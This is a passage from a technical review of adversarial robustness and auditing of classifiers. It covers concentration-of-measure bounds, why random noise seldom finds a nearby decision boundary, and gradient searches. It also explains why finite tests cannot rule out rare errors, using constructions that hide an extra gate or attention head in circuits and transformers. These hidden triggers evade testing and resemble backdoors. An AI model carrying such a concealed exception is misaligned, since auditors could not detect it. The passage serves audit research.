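For a class that fills the cube evenly, U = 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is 99.3%. Two random points in the 4,096-dimensional cube are about 26 apart, so a distance of 1 is small. But if the classifier is perfect over the whole cube, the nearby input that it classifies differently also has a different true label. The theorem then shows that the classes themselves almost touch, which is a property of the task rather than a flaw in the classifier.

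Shafahi and colleagues also give an inequality for the number of coordinates changed. If an error set fills 1% of the 4,096-dimensional cube, at least half of the cube is within 148 pixel changes of it, or 3.6% of the image. For the loan application with twenty fields, the same inequality gives eleven fields. This result is less useful, because we already know that changing eleven answers might change the decision.

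### The reply: real inputs may not concentrate

All these results assume that the inputs spread out over the space. Even a mild restriction on that spread can increase the factor U enough to make the theorem uninformative. Suppose images of one class use only half of each pixel's range but fill that smaller cube evenly. In 4,096 dimensions the smaller cube has a volume of 2⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶, so U is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The bound then stays below zero until ε reaches about 30, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the full cube.

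Shafahi and colleagues show that higher dimension alone need not make images easier to attack. They enlarged the handwritten digits in MNIST, which are 28 by 28 pixels, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the dimension, but they prove that it only doubles the Euclidean distance needed to fool every classifier. The Euclidean norm of each image also doubles, so the distance stays the same relative to the norm. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, which they attribute to the greater variety of photographs. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure.

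Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, work out which distributions allow a robust classifier when inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. If some classifier is right everywhere within ε of all but a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class must have all but a fraction δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to it. This is because robustly classified inputs must be at least ε inside their region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is within ε of its boundary. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the fraction left is at most about 10⁻¹³³.

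Data with any structure can meet this condition easily. Small sets alone don't guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same small set, but Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the sets are also well separated. In their example on the sphere, one class lies at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut through the sphere separates them perfectly. In high dimensions almost none of the second class is near the cut, and a perturbation of 0.01 can carry only about a tenth of the first class across it. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the sphere doesn't apply, because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

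### Measuring concentration from data

Gilmer and colleagues already had evidence that real images might behave differently. They found a set that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate required.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general method. For an error rate α and a distance ε, they looked for a set that contains at least a fraction α of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. If such a set has a small neighbourhood, errors at that rate don't have to be close to most images. Nobody can search all possible sets, so they used simple shapes, with the space outside a union of boxes for largest-coordinate distance and a union of balls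 for Euclidean distance. They fitted the shapes on one part of the data and measured the neighbourhoods on another.

On CIFAR-10 they found a set that contained 5.9% of the images and had only 18.1% of the images within 8/255 of it, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. They then compared their search results with a classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. That classifier was wrong on 12.7% of ordinary images, and attacks within 8/255 raised its error rate to 53%. The search found a set of about the same size as the classifier's original error set, with only 29% of the images within that distance. On MNIST the two figures were much closer, at 10.7% for the classifier under attack and 8.3% for the search, which suggested that the MNIST classifier was near the limit.

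That suggestion didn't last. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut. They first checked the method on 784-dimensional normal data, for which theory gives the answer. The smallest possible neighbourhood in one test was 84.13%, and they found 84.18%. The 2019 method had found no set whose neighbourhood was smaller than the whole sample. On images the new estimates were far lower than the old ones:

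| Images | Minimum size of the error set | Largest change to any pixel value | Images within that distance, 2019 | Images within that distance, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An error set containing 5% of CIFAR-10 images can thus have barely more than 6% of them within the usual attack distance. The results are similar for Euclidean distance. If images filled the cube evenly, at least 79% of them would lie within a distance of 0.98 from any error set containing 5% of them. On real CIFAR-10 images, Mahloujifar and colleagues found sets containing about 5% of the images with only 6.5% within that distance.

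These figures are trustworthy because they can be checked on a finite test set. One suitable set of errors is enough to show that most inputs need not be close to an error. Once that set is fixed, estimating the share of inputs in its neighbourhood is the same task as estimating an error rate, so the margin of error doesn't depend on the input dimension. With 30,000 held-out images, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.8 percentage points.

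But the example is a set of images, not a trained classifier, and Prescott and colleagues say that a classifier with exactly those errors may or may not be learnable. The search also doesn't account for what the images show. For example, a half-space might contain the brightest 5% of photographs, and no sensible training method would produce a classifier that misclassifies all of those and nothing else. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) similarly argues that any estimate of the best achievable robustness has to take the labels into account. The best robustness that trainable classifiers can achieve may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

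### Low-dimensional data can help either side

Real images probably lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels, which is one reason their density can be so high. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi showed in 2018 that concentration still applies if a smooth function generates the images from normally distributed random numbers. For an error rate of 0.1%, half of the random inputs to the generator lie within a distance of 3.09 of one that produces an error. If the generator turns a step of length 1 into an image change of at most L, half of the images lie within 3.09 × L of an error. The strength of this result depends on L and on whether real photographs resemble the generator's output. Prescott and colleagues object that a generator's distribution may differ from the real one.

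Low-dimensional data can also leave a classifier vulnerable off the surface on which the data lie. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers a classifier that is right everywhere on that surface. An attacker can still move a point off the surface, and the number of directions for doing so grows with the number of extra dimensions in the surrounding space. A test set drawn from the surface contains no information about these directions. Confining the data to a thin surface therefore makes a robust classifier possible, but also gives a trained classifier more directions in which to err.

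They also prove that no single boundary is best for every distance measure. On Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres, the best boundary for Euclidean distance runs halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary for largest-coordinate distance comes within a Euclidean distance of about 0.033 of the inner sphere. Even the best possible classifier can therefore have a certificate for one distance and a poor result for the other.

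### Is the dispute settled?

The theorems are correct and undisputed, but the claim that concentration of measure is the main reason image classifiers are easy to fool has not held up. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 measurements are strong evidence against it. Newer theory still relies on assumptions about the network or the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, whereas an auditor deals with trained ones. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also requires the data to satisfy an isoperimetric condition.

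It is still unclear why trained classifiers are so much worse than the geometry requires, and why high resolution seems to make them worse still. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this with three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. They estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting the tightest box around its images, with sides aligned to the main directions in which the images vary. At 32 by 32 pixels, a typical class of seeds fitted into a box with a volume of roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. For classes that compact, Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing for typical changes per pixel value below about half of the full brightness range. Actual attacks needed changes of around a hundredth to a thousandth of the range.

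The box volumes are probably too small. Each seed class had only 300 original photographs, and the researchers made 100 altered copies of each to have enough points for the calculation. A few hundred photographs and their copies will look compact in thousands of dimensions even if the full class is not. But the estimates would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude to make the bound useful.

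They then trained 192 networks, including some with defences against attack, on the same images at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks got easier as the resolution rose. For one undefended network on the seed images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell from 1.7 millionths to 0.17 millionths. In Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, the fundamental limit on the mean squared change stays constant, so this drop needs another explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from how the geometry interacts with real data or from the design of the networks.

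All these measurements are on benchmark images. A hospital could test whether the cap argument applies to its scans by running Prescott and colleagues' search, which needs only the scans, not the classifier. If the scans concentrated, any measurable error rate would limit the robustness that a vendor could honestly claim. If they didn't, a robust classifier with the same error rate might exist, but the hospital still wouldn't know whether its own classifier was robust.

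## Why random noise around an input rarely finds a nearby boundary

To learn how close its classifier's boundary is to a particular scan, a hospital could add random noise to the scan many times and count how often the answer changes. This requires only query access and no labels. If 2,000 noisy copies all get the original answer, then by the rule of three, at 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of such noise changes the answer. This certificate is valid, and it is useful if the noise resembles what the scanner produces, but it gives little information about the distance to the boundary. In high dimensions, almost all random noise runs nearly parallel to the nearest part of the boundary. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) includes the rarity of answer-changing perturbations in its definition of an adversarial attack, since a few random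 samples would find one if they were common.

### How much of the noise crosses a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near the input is flat and lies at distance e. The auditor draws noisy copies of the input uniformly from a ball of radius d around it, with d larger than e. The boundary cuts a cap off the ball, and a copy gets a different answer only if it falls in the cap, so the chance of a different answer is the cap's share of the ball's volume.

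Sutton and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, bound this share by fitting the cap inside a smaller half-ball. By Pythagoras, the flat base of the cap has radius √(d² − e²), and no point of the cap is farther than that from the centre of the base. The cap therefore fits into a half-ball of that radius. Volume in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of the radius, so

$$\Pr(\text{answer changes})\le\frac12\left(1-\frac{e^2}{d^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

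For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. If the noise ball's radius is five times the distance to the boundary, the chance is at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so an auditor would need more than 10²⁷ noisy copies to expect a single changed answer. With a radius of ten times the distance, the chance is at most about 10⁻⁷. (The exact value is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.)

Random noise is much more likely to change the answer for the loan application, which has only twenty fields. At d = 2e, the bound is 2.8% and the exact probability is 0.76%, or one noisy copy in 132. With about 400 copies, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. At the same ratio in 3,072 dimensions, the chance per copy is below 10⁻¹⁹².

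The shape of the noise distribution hardly matters. Sutton and colleagues point out that uniform noise in a cube and normally distributed noise also have almost constant length in high dimensions, so both behave much like noise drawn from a ball of the right radius.

### Noise has to be about √n times longer than an attack

Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so almost every draw has a length of about d. As with a random point on the sphere, its component towards the nearest boundary point is roughly normal, here with standard deviation d/√n. For this standard deviation to equal the distance to the boundary, e, d must be about √n × e. A noisy copy then crosses the boundary if a standard normal variable exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. This length is 55 times e for the small colour image and 388 times e for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

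Setting the noise per pixel doesn't avoid the problem. Normal noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value has a component of size σ in every direction, so the chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance e depends only on e/σ, not on the dimension n. But the total length of the noise is σ√n, and σ must be comparable to e for the noise to cross the boundary often. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described below, the average successful attack on a test image had a length between 0.35 and 1.47, depending on the pair of classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation that large would obscure the image, and a classifier could reasonably change its answer.

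Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a more general relation. They choose m directions at random and look for the shortest perturbation that uses only combinations of those directions. If the boundary is flat, its length is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\;e$$

With m = 1, the perturbation can only move along one random line, and the √n factor returns. With m = n, it can move in any direction, and its minimum length is the true distance e. Because of the square root, an attacker who controls a random 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the best possible one, which may still be invisible on a large photograph. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier that withstands random noise will also withstand noise that someone has steered slightly.

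They measured the shortest perturbations for four networks on 1,000 images each. With 1% of the directions, the average length was between 4% and 10% above the formula's prediction. They also proved that the relation holds up to constant factors for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. This condition is severe for a single random direction. At n = 3,072, a ball of radius at least 15,000 × e must fit against the boundary on both sides at every point. They did not measure this curvature because doing so is difficult in high dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries and found them almost flat except where the boundaries of two classes met.

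If the auditor knew that the boundary was flat, they could also use this relation to certify a distance from a noise test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the cap formula of the previous section for a ball of radius d, in which a cap that holds a fraction ρ of the ball begins about zd/√n from the centre, where z is again the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. After 2,000 noisy copies with no changed answer, ρ is at most 0.15%, and z is 2.97. For n = 3,072, the boundary is then at least d/19 away. To certify a distance of 0.5, the auditor would need noise of length 9.3, or about 0.17 per pixel value. A million copies would reduce the required length only to 6.1. But the certificate depends entirely on the boundary being flat, because a thin spike of another class could come much closer to the input and still occupy less than 0.15%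 of the ball.

### What noise found on real images

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with attacks on four sets of images. For CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and German traffic signs, they trained a separate network to tell each pair of classes apart. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They attacked every correctly classified image by moving it in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and recorded the length of the shortest move that caused a misclassification. For each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random noise vectors, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length.

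The table gives their results on test images. For the first three datasets, each figure is the median over pairs of consecutively numbered classes. The last three columns show the share of vulnerable images for which at least one of the 2,000 noise vectors changed the answer.

| Images | Pixel values | Vulnerable to attack | Changed by noise, radius 2 × attack | 5 × attack | 10 × attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
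| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The criterion behind these figures is lenient, since an image counts if noise changes the answer in just one of 2,000 tries. An attack of length 0.39 made the network misclassify one picture of an aeroplane, but noise ten times as long changed the answer in only 4 of 2,000 tries. An auditor who tried a hundred noisy copies of that picture would probably have seen no change.

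The CIFAR-10 median is also a little misleading. At ten times the attack length, the share for each of the nine neighbouring pairs is either below 17% or above 40%, and the median is the lowest of the values above 40%. Across all 45 pairs, the share ranges from 5% to 59%, with a median of 29%.

Training on noisy images did not help much either. When Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to 1 in either direction to every pixel value during training, the median test accuracy on the neighbouring CIFAR-10 pairs fell from 96% to 84%, and the median share of correctly classified images that were vulnerable rose from 90% to 97%.

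### Why more answers changed than a flat boundary allows

The experiments support the general claim that noise is a poor way to find a nearby boundary, but noise succeeded far more often than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. In 3,072 dimensions, a noise vector ten times as long as the attack has at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of crossing a flat boundary. With 2,000 vectors per image, noise should therefore change the classifier's answer for at most one vulnerable image in 5,000. On CIFAR-10 it did so for about 41%. For ImageNet the formula gives a chance of around 10⁻³²⁹ per vector, yet the answer changed for one or two images in a hundred. Sutton and colleagues reused the same 2,000 noise vectors for every image, which makes the share of images affected more variable but doesn't raise it on average.

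The simplest explanation is that the recorded attacks were longer than necessary. Sutton and colleagues searched along only one line from each image, and they note that this gives an upper bound on the true distance. The formula is extremely sensitive to this distance. If the boundary were flat and its true distance were 0.62 of the recorded one, noise would change the answer for 41% of the images. The attacks would then be about 1.6 times as long as necessary, which is quite plausible for a search that never corrects its direction. To match the 2.6% at five times the attack length, the true distance would have to be 0.38 of the recorded one, so no single ratio fits both figures. A mixture in which most attacks are slightly too long and a few are much too long would fit both.

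Some of the attacks must have been much longer than necessary, because the search tried lengths in steps of about 0.02. An image 0.001 from the boundary would be recorded as 0.02 away, so noise of "ten times the attack length" would be 200 times the true distance. This could explain many of the changed answers on ImageNet, where some images are probably very close to a boundary between two similar classes.

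The other possible explanation is that the boundary curves towards the image, so noise can reach it by going sideways. A slight curve is enough, since a spherical boundary enclosing the image, with a radius 133 times the distance e, would produce the 41%. Sutton and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for curved boundaries whose slope relative to a flat surface is at most L. This replaces the ratio e/d in the bound with e/d − L. When the noise is ten times the distance e, a slope of 0.03 is enough to make the bound consistent with the 41%, and at a slope of 0.1 the bound no longer rules anything out. The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiments, but mostly because its bound is so weak for long noise vectors.

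Multiple flat pieces of boundary around each image could also raise the count, but each image would need about 15,000 of them on average, all at distance e, which seems unlikely.

Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 measurements suggest that overlong attacks matter more than curvature. Curvature of the size just described would reduce the shortest perturbation in a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions to about 0.78 times the length predicted for a flat boundary, but they measured 1.10 times that length on CIFAR-10. This is only a hint, because they used a different network. The Fashion-MNIST results don't show which matters more, because Sutton and colleagues copied each greyscale value into three colour channels, and the flat formula's prediction depends on whether the copies count as separate dimensions. They found that noise ten times as long as the attack changed the answer for 57%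 of the images, whereas the formula predicts 99% with 784 dimensions and 0.1% with 2,352.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions. They suggest that noise did worst on ImageNet because its images have the most dimensions. More dimensions should make noise less effective, but the formula for a flat boundary predicts a far larger drop than they observed.

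### Whether a lower effective dimension helps

A network may be insensitive to most of the directions in which an image can vary. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, many of which were shared between images. From 100 training images they extracted 200 shared directions. Noise confined to these directions changed the network's answers much more often than noise of the same length outside them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) similarly found that networks identify classes by a few strongly curved directions, and that disregarding the flat ones should not noticeably change the predictions.

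Ordinary noise spreads over all 3,072 directions whether or not the network responds to them, so its component towards a flat boundary is still d/√3,072, and the cap formula still needs 3,072 rather than 200. The lower number helps only an auditor who knows the 200 important directions and confines the noise to them. In the 2017 measurements, about 64% of the length of an adversarial perturbation lay within these directions for one of the networks, compared with 25% for random noise. If the boundary is flat, noise confined to these directions crosses it 16% of the time at a length of 22 × e instead of 55 × e. However, the researchers needed the network's second derivatives to find the directions, and an auditor with that much access has better tools than noise.

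### When the data lie very close to the boundary

Sutton and colleagues use a simple model to show how a classifier can pass both an accuracy test and a noise test. Each class is spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the classifier cuts the space halfway between the two centres. With 3,072 dimensions and centres 0.2 apart, the balls overlap almost completely, yet the classifier is wrong on at most one input in ten million, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat cut through its centre. For the same reason, a perturbation of length 0.2 can push all but one in ten million inputs over the boundary. But random noise of length 0.5 causes a wrong answer at most 0.11% of the time.

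In this model, attacks also provably carry over from one input to another. If a perturbation takes one input 0.2 past the boundary, it also fools the classifier on nearly every other input of the same class. An auditor who finds one such perturbation should therefore try it on the rest of the test set. For real networks, however, *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that flat boundaries only partly explain why a single perturbation can fool a network on most images, and that a full explanation must include curvature.

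Random noise finds the boundary much more often if the model has no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues cut a single ball in half and assign each half to a different class. The classifier that separates the halves makes no errors, but a noise vector of length 0.5 changes its answer about 15% of the time, however high the dimension. If they pull the halves apart by any fixed distance, the probability again falls exponentially as the dimension grows. They conclude that random noise fails to reveal the classifier's vulnerability because of the gap between the data and the boundary.

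This follows from the √n relation. In the model without a gap, a typical input is about 1/√n from the cut, so noise of length 0.5 is about √n/2 times that distance. Noise reaches the boundary when the data lie extremely close to it. Such a classifier is seriously unreliable because ordinary disturbances change its answers, and a noise test can detect this with little computation. Classifiers that pass the test may still be vulnerable to short, well-aimed perturbations.

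### Searching for the boundary instead

An auditor who can read the model's parameters can search for a nearby boundary with the gradient of the loss instead of random noise. Sutton and colleagues prove that in the two-ball model this gradient points straight at the boundary. In their experiments, an attack using a single gradient and at most 256 trial lengths per image made the CIFAR-10 networks misclassify a median of 90% of the test images they had classified correctly. Trying 2,000 noise vectors no longer than the successful attack changed the answer for at most 0.26% of the vulnerable test images in any pair of classes.

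If a classifier returns its scores as well as its answers, an auditor without access to the parameters can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes about 3,000 queries for a small colour image.

If a search succeeds, the auditor can show the vendor two nearly identical scans that the classifier labels differently, and anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on both. This proves that the boundary is no farther from the first scan than the second scan is, no matter how the auditor found the pair.

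The boundary can be close to an image even when a search fails to find it. Sutton and colleagues' search failed on about 10% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and 47% of those from Fashion-MNIST. But it followed only one line from each image and stopped at a length of 5, so a slightly different direction might have worked. Also, if a network's output is extremely close to 0 or 1, the loss they used has almost no slope, and rounding errors can leave the search without a usable direction.

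The asymmetry remains when an auditor runs the search on a random sample of correctly classified scans. If the search succeeds on 900 of 1,000, then at 95% confidence at least 88% of such scans are vulnerable at the distance tested. If it succeeds on none, the auditor can conclude that this search would work on at most 0.3% of such scans, but has no bound on how often a better search would succeed.

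## The case that no practical number of examples rules out rare failures

A classifier can be right on every input an auditor tries and wrong on others, even if the auditor uses a clever search instead of random noise. For many types of classifier, the number of examples needed to rule this out grows exponentially with the number of input fields, however well the auditor chooses the examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give the most precise version of this argument.

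### Certifying by elimination

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis treat an audit as a process of elimination. The auditor starts with a list of functions that the classifier might be computing, one of which is the correct rule. Each labelled example rules out every function that gives it a different label. A set of examples certifies the classifier if it leaves only the correct rule. They call such a set a certificate, but "certifying set" is clearer because it consists of examples, not a statement.

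Suppose a lender's classifier should approve anyone who answers yes to at least two of three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight possible applications. If an auditor knows that the classifier counts the yeses and compares the count with some cut-off, two examples are enough to check that it refuses an applicant with one yes and approves an applicant with two. Now suppose the classifier might instead be one of eight faulty versions, each wrong on a different application and right on the other seven. Each example can rule out only one faulty version, so the auditor has to try all eight applications.

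The general rule, called the disjoint-disagreement principle, is that if there are T faulty functions and no two of them are wrong on the same input, every certifying set contains at least T examples. Choosing each example after seeing the earlier results doesn't lower this minimum, because a correct classifier gives the expected answer every time, so the auditor learns nothing about where to look next.

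### Why one extra gate is enough

The faulty versions matter because they can be almost as simple as the correct rule. A threshold gate multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit is a network of these gates, and the last gate gives the answer.

A faulty version of the circuit has one extra gate that detects a chosen pattern of values on t of the n yes-or-no inputs, such as yes, no, yes. For this pattern, the gate counts yes as 1 and no as 0, adds the first and third values, subtracts the second, and outputs 1 if the total reaches 2, which happens only for yes, no, yes. Its output goes to the last gate with a weight large enough to outweigh everything else there, so the new gate determines the circuit's output when the pattern is present. Otherwise it contributes zero, and the circuit works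 as before.

There are 2^t possible patterns, and no input matches two of them, so no two faulty versions make an error on the same input. A certifying set therefore needs at least 2^t examples if the auditor can't rule out one extra gate. Since t can be as large as n, the set may have to include every possible input. The result holds for every function that a threshold circuit with at least two layers can compute.

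Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also work out a case in which the smaller problem is easy. Their rule accepts an application if exactly one answer is yes or if all of them are, and two gates can compute it. With twenty questions, the 232 applications with 0, 1, 2, 19 or 20 yeses are enough to rule out every other circuit of at most two gates. If the circuit might have three gates, the auditor needs all 1,048,576 applications.

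They prove the same kind of result for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models. An attention head is a component that collects information from different positions in the input, and in their version it uses only the positions with the highest score. The added head gives a score of 2 to every position that contradicts the chosen pattern, 1 to every position that matches it, and 0 to positions outside the pattern. If any position contradicts the pattern, the head uses only the contradicting positions and outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs 1. The network also needs six more numbers at each position, four to record whether the position matches and two to carry the head's output to the final step, where it overrides the answer.

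An auditor's assumptions about the classifier can thus matter far more than the choice of examples. But trained networks usually have many more parameters than their task requires, so an auditor can rarely claim that a network has too few to encode an exception.

Exceptions need not look contrived either. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for a pair of numbers. One accepts if the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other accepts only if it is greater. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 65,536 cases if each is a random 16-bit number. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than 32,768 random examples, any method of deciding which rule produced the labels will be wrong at least a quarter of the time for one of the two rules. For 32-bit numbers, the threshold is 2.1 billion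 examples. An auditor who can query the classifier can settle the question with one pair of equal numbers, but only if they think to try it. A lender's specification would probably prompt them to, whereas nothing would prompt them to try yes, no, yes on three particular questions.

### Trained networks that check additions

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested whether training produces such exceptions without anyone building them in. They trained small transformers to check sums. Each input consists of two binary numbers and a proposed total, and the network should accept if the total is right. They trained 150 networks for each of three number lengths, and also supplied the correct digits and carries during training to help the networks learn.

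A network passed only if it made no errors on two fixed checks, one drawn from the training data and one from separate validation data. Each check used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. For every pair, the network had to accept the correct sum and reject every sum that differed from it in one binary digit. The researchers then tested the passing networks on a quarter of all possible pairs, held out of both training and validation.

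| Length of the numbers | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

The share of faulty networks rose from under 1% to 29%. One likely reason is that the checks hardly grew while the number of possible inputs grew enormously. The training check covered 44% of the available training pairs for 8-bit numbers and 0.2% for 12-bit numbers.

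At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks were wrong on the same held-out example, so the smallest set that exposes all ten has ten examples, one for each network. An auditor who doesn't know where the errors are and samples the held-out set at random needs 3,010,601 examples, or 96% of the set, for a 95% chance of exposing all ten. The number is this high mainly because one network has only one error. For a network with five errors, the median, about 1.4 million examples give a 95% chance of exposing it.

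The lack of overlap is not very surprising, because the ten networks made 72 errors between them, and 72 errors scattered at random over three million examples would almost certainly not overlap. Still, it suggests that the networks weren't all failing on the same few hard sums. At 12 bits there was some overlap, since 40 examples are enough to expose all 44 faulty networks. Random scattering would probably have produced no overlap, so a few hard cases seem to have caused errors in more than one network.

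The errors were also unevenly spread. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis looked at a smaller set that contains, for each pair, only the correct total and the three totals with one of the highest digits changed. At 10 bits, this set has a third of the held-out examples but 90% of the errors. A better choice of inputs therefore helps, but even exhaustive testing on the smaller set would have missed one of the faulty 12-bit networks, which had no errors there.

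### A small error rate can cover a vast number of inputs

These results are consistent with the error-rate bounds. The validation check for 12-bit numbers used 280,000 examples. Even if these had been independent draws, the rule of three would only have bounded the error rate at about one in 93,000. The worst of the 44 faulty networks was wrong on one in 201,000 held-out examples, a rate below that bound.

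The bounds for circuits also reflect how rare the errors are. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis construct 1,024 faulty circuits for checking 10-bit sums. Each accepts any total when the first number has one particular value, a different value for each circuit, so any certifying set needs at least 1,024 examples. But each circuit is wrong on about one in a thousand of the 2.1 billion possible inputs, so roughly 10,200 random examples would expose all of them with a probability of at least 95%. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the numbers only because the errors become exponentially rarer.

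The disagreement is about whether to count errors or measure their probability. If the auditor accepts an error rate of 0.1% over all inputs, the size of the smallest certifying set no longer grows exponentially for these types of circuit and transformer. But for scans of 64 by 64 pixels, where each pixel is either black or white, 0.1% of all possible images is a 1,231-digit number. If the auditor allows only a number of errors that grows no faster than some power of n, the exponential lower bound applies again.

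Almost none of those images will ever reach a hospital, so the count matters only if the errors are concentrated in the part of the space that hospital images come from. The framework also assumes that every input has a correct answer, which is true of sums but not of images of random static. For scans and loans, it applies better to properties that don't need labels, such as a requirement that the decision never depend on age. An extra gate could break that requirement for only one combination of the other answers.

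### Perfect scores and unstable answers

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis study wrong answers, while Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, ask whether we can infer anything about robustness from a perfect test score. The theorem in the 2023 paper has several parts, with very different consequences for an auditor.

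The argument uses an artificial task in n dimensions. Half of the cases belong to class 1 and lie at the corners of a small cube, where every coordinate is 1/√n or −1/√n. The cube has 2^n corners, all equally likely. Class 0 cases lie outside a slightly larger cube, so there is a gap between the classes.

In part (i), a network answers 1 for every point inside the small cube or on its surface, and 0 everywhere else. It makes no errors on training, test or future data, but every case in class 1 is on the decision boundary. If random noise moves such a case slightly, the case stays in the cube only if every coordinate moves inwards, which has a probability of 1/2^n in n dimensions. With twenty dimensions, noise changes the answer more than 99.9999% of the time. There is a 99.97% probability that a data set of 10,000 cases contains at least 4,800 that are unstable in this way. A single random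 noise vector, added to all 4,800, has at least a 99.5% probability of changing every answer.

Part (ii) shows that the same type of network can be both accurate and robust. If the network's boundary is a cube halfway in size between the small one and the larger one, it still classifies every case correctly, and small perturbations no longer change its answers. The robust network differs from the fragile one only in the constants added at each unit. By scaling all the weights up or down, Bastounis and colleagues can make the difference between the two sets of parameters arbitrarily small or large. Both networks have zero loss, so a developer who chooses between them by test error has no reason to prefer the robust one. Training methods that keep the parameters small don't help, because shrinking the parameters in this way doesn't move the boundary.

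An auditor with query access can easily tell these two networks apart by adding one noise vector to each of ten test cases from class 1. This would almost certainly change all ten of the fragile network's predictions and none of the robust network's. Bastounis and colleagues include "undetectability" in the theorem's title, but in part (i) the term applies only to the loss. Part (i) is therefore a good argument against relying on the error rate alone, but not against testing in general.

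Part (iii) is about the robust network, and its first half, (a), changes where the data lie. If the class 1 cases sit at the corners of the robust network's own cube, it becomes as fragile as the other network was. Robustness therefore depends on where the inputs lie. An auditor who draws test cases from the new distribution would again find the problem by adding a little noise.

Part (iii b) is harder to deal with. Here only k of the 2^n corners move out to the robust network's boundary, and the rest stay where they were. A random case lands on one of the moved corners with probability

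$$\frac{k}{2^{n+1}}$$

and M training and test cases contain none of them with probability (1 − k/2^(n+1))^M. With twenty dimensions and one moved corner, 10,000 cases miss it 99.5% of the time. The auditor could then prove local robustness at every single test case, with no mistakes, and one future case in 2.1 million would still be unstable to arbitrarily small changes. Noise doesn't help, since the auditor has no reason to add it at a corner that isn't in the data.

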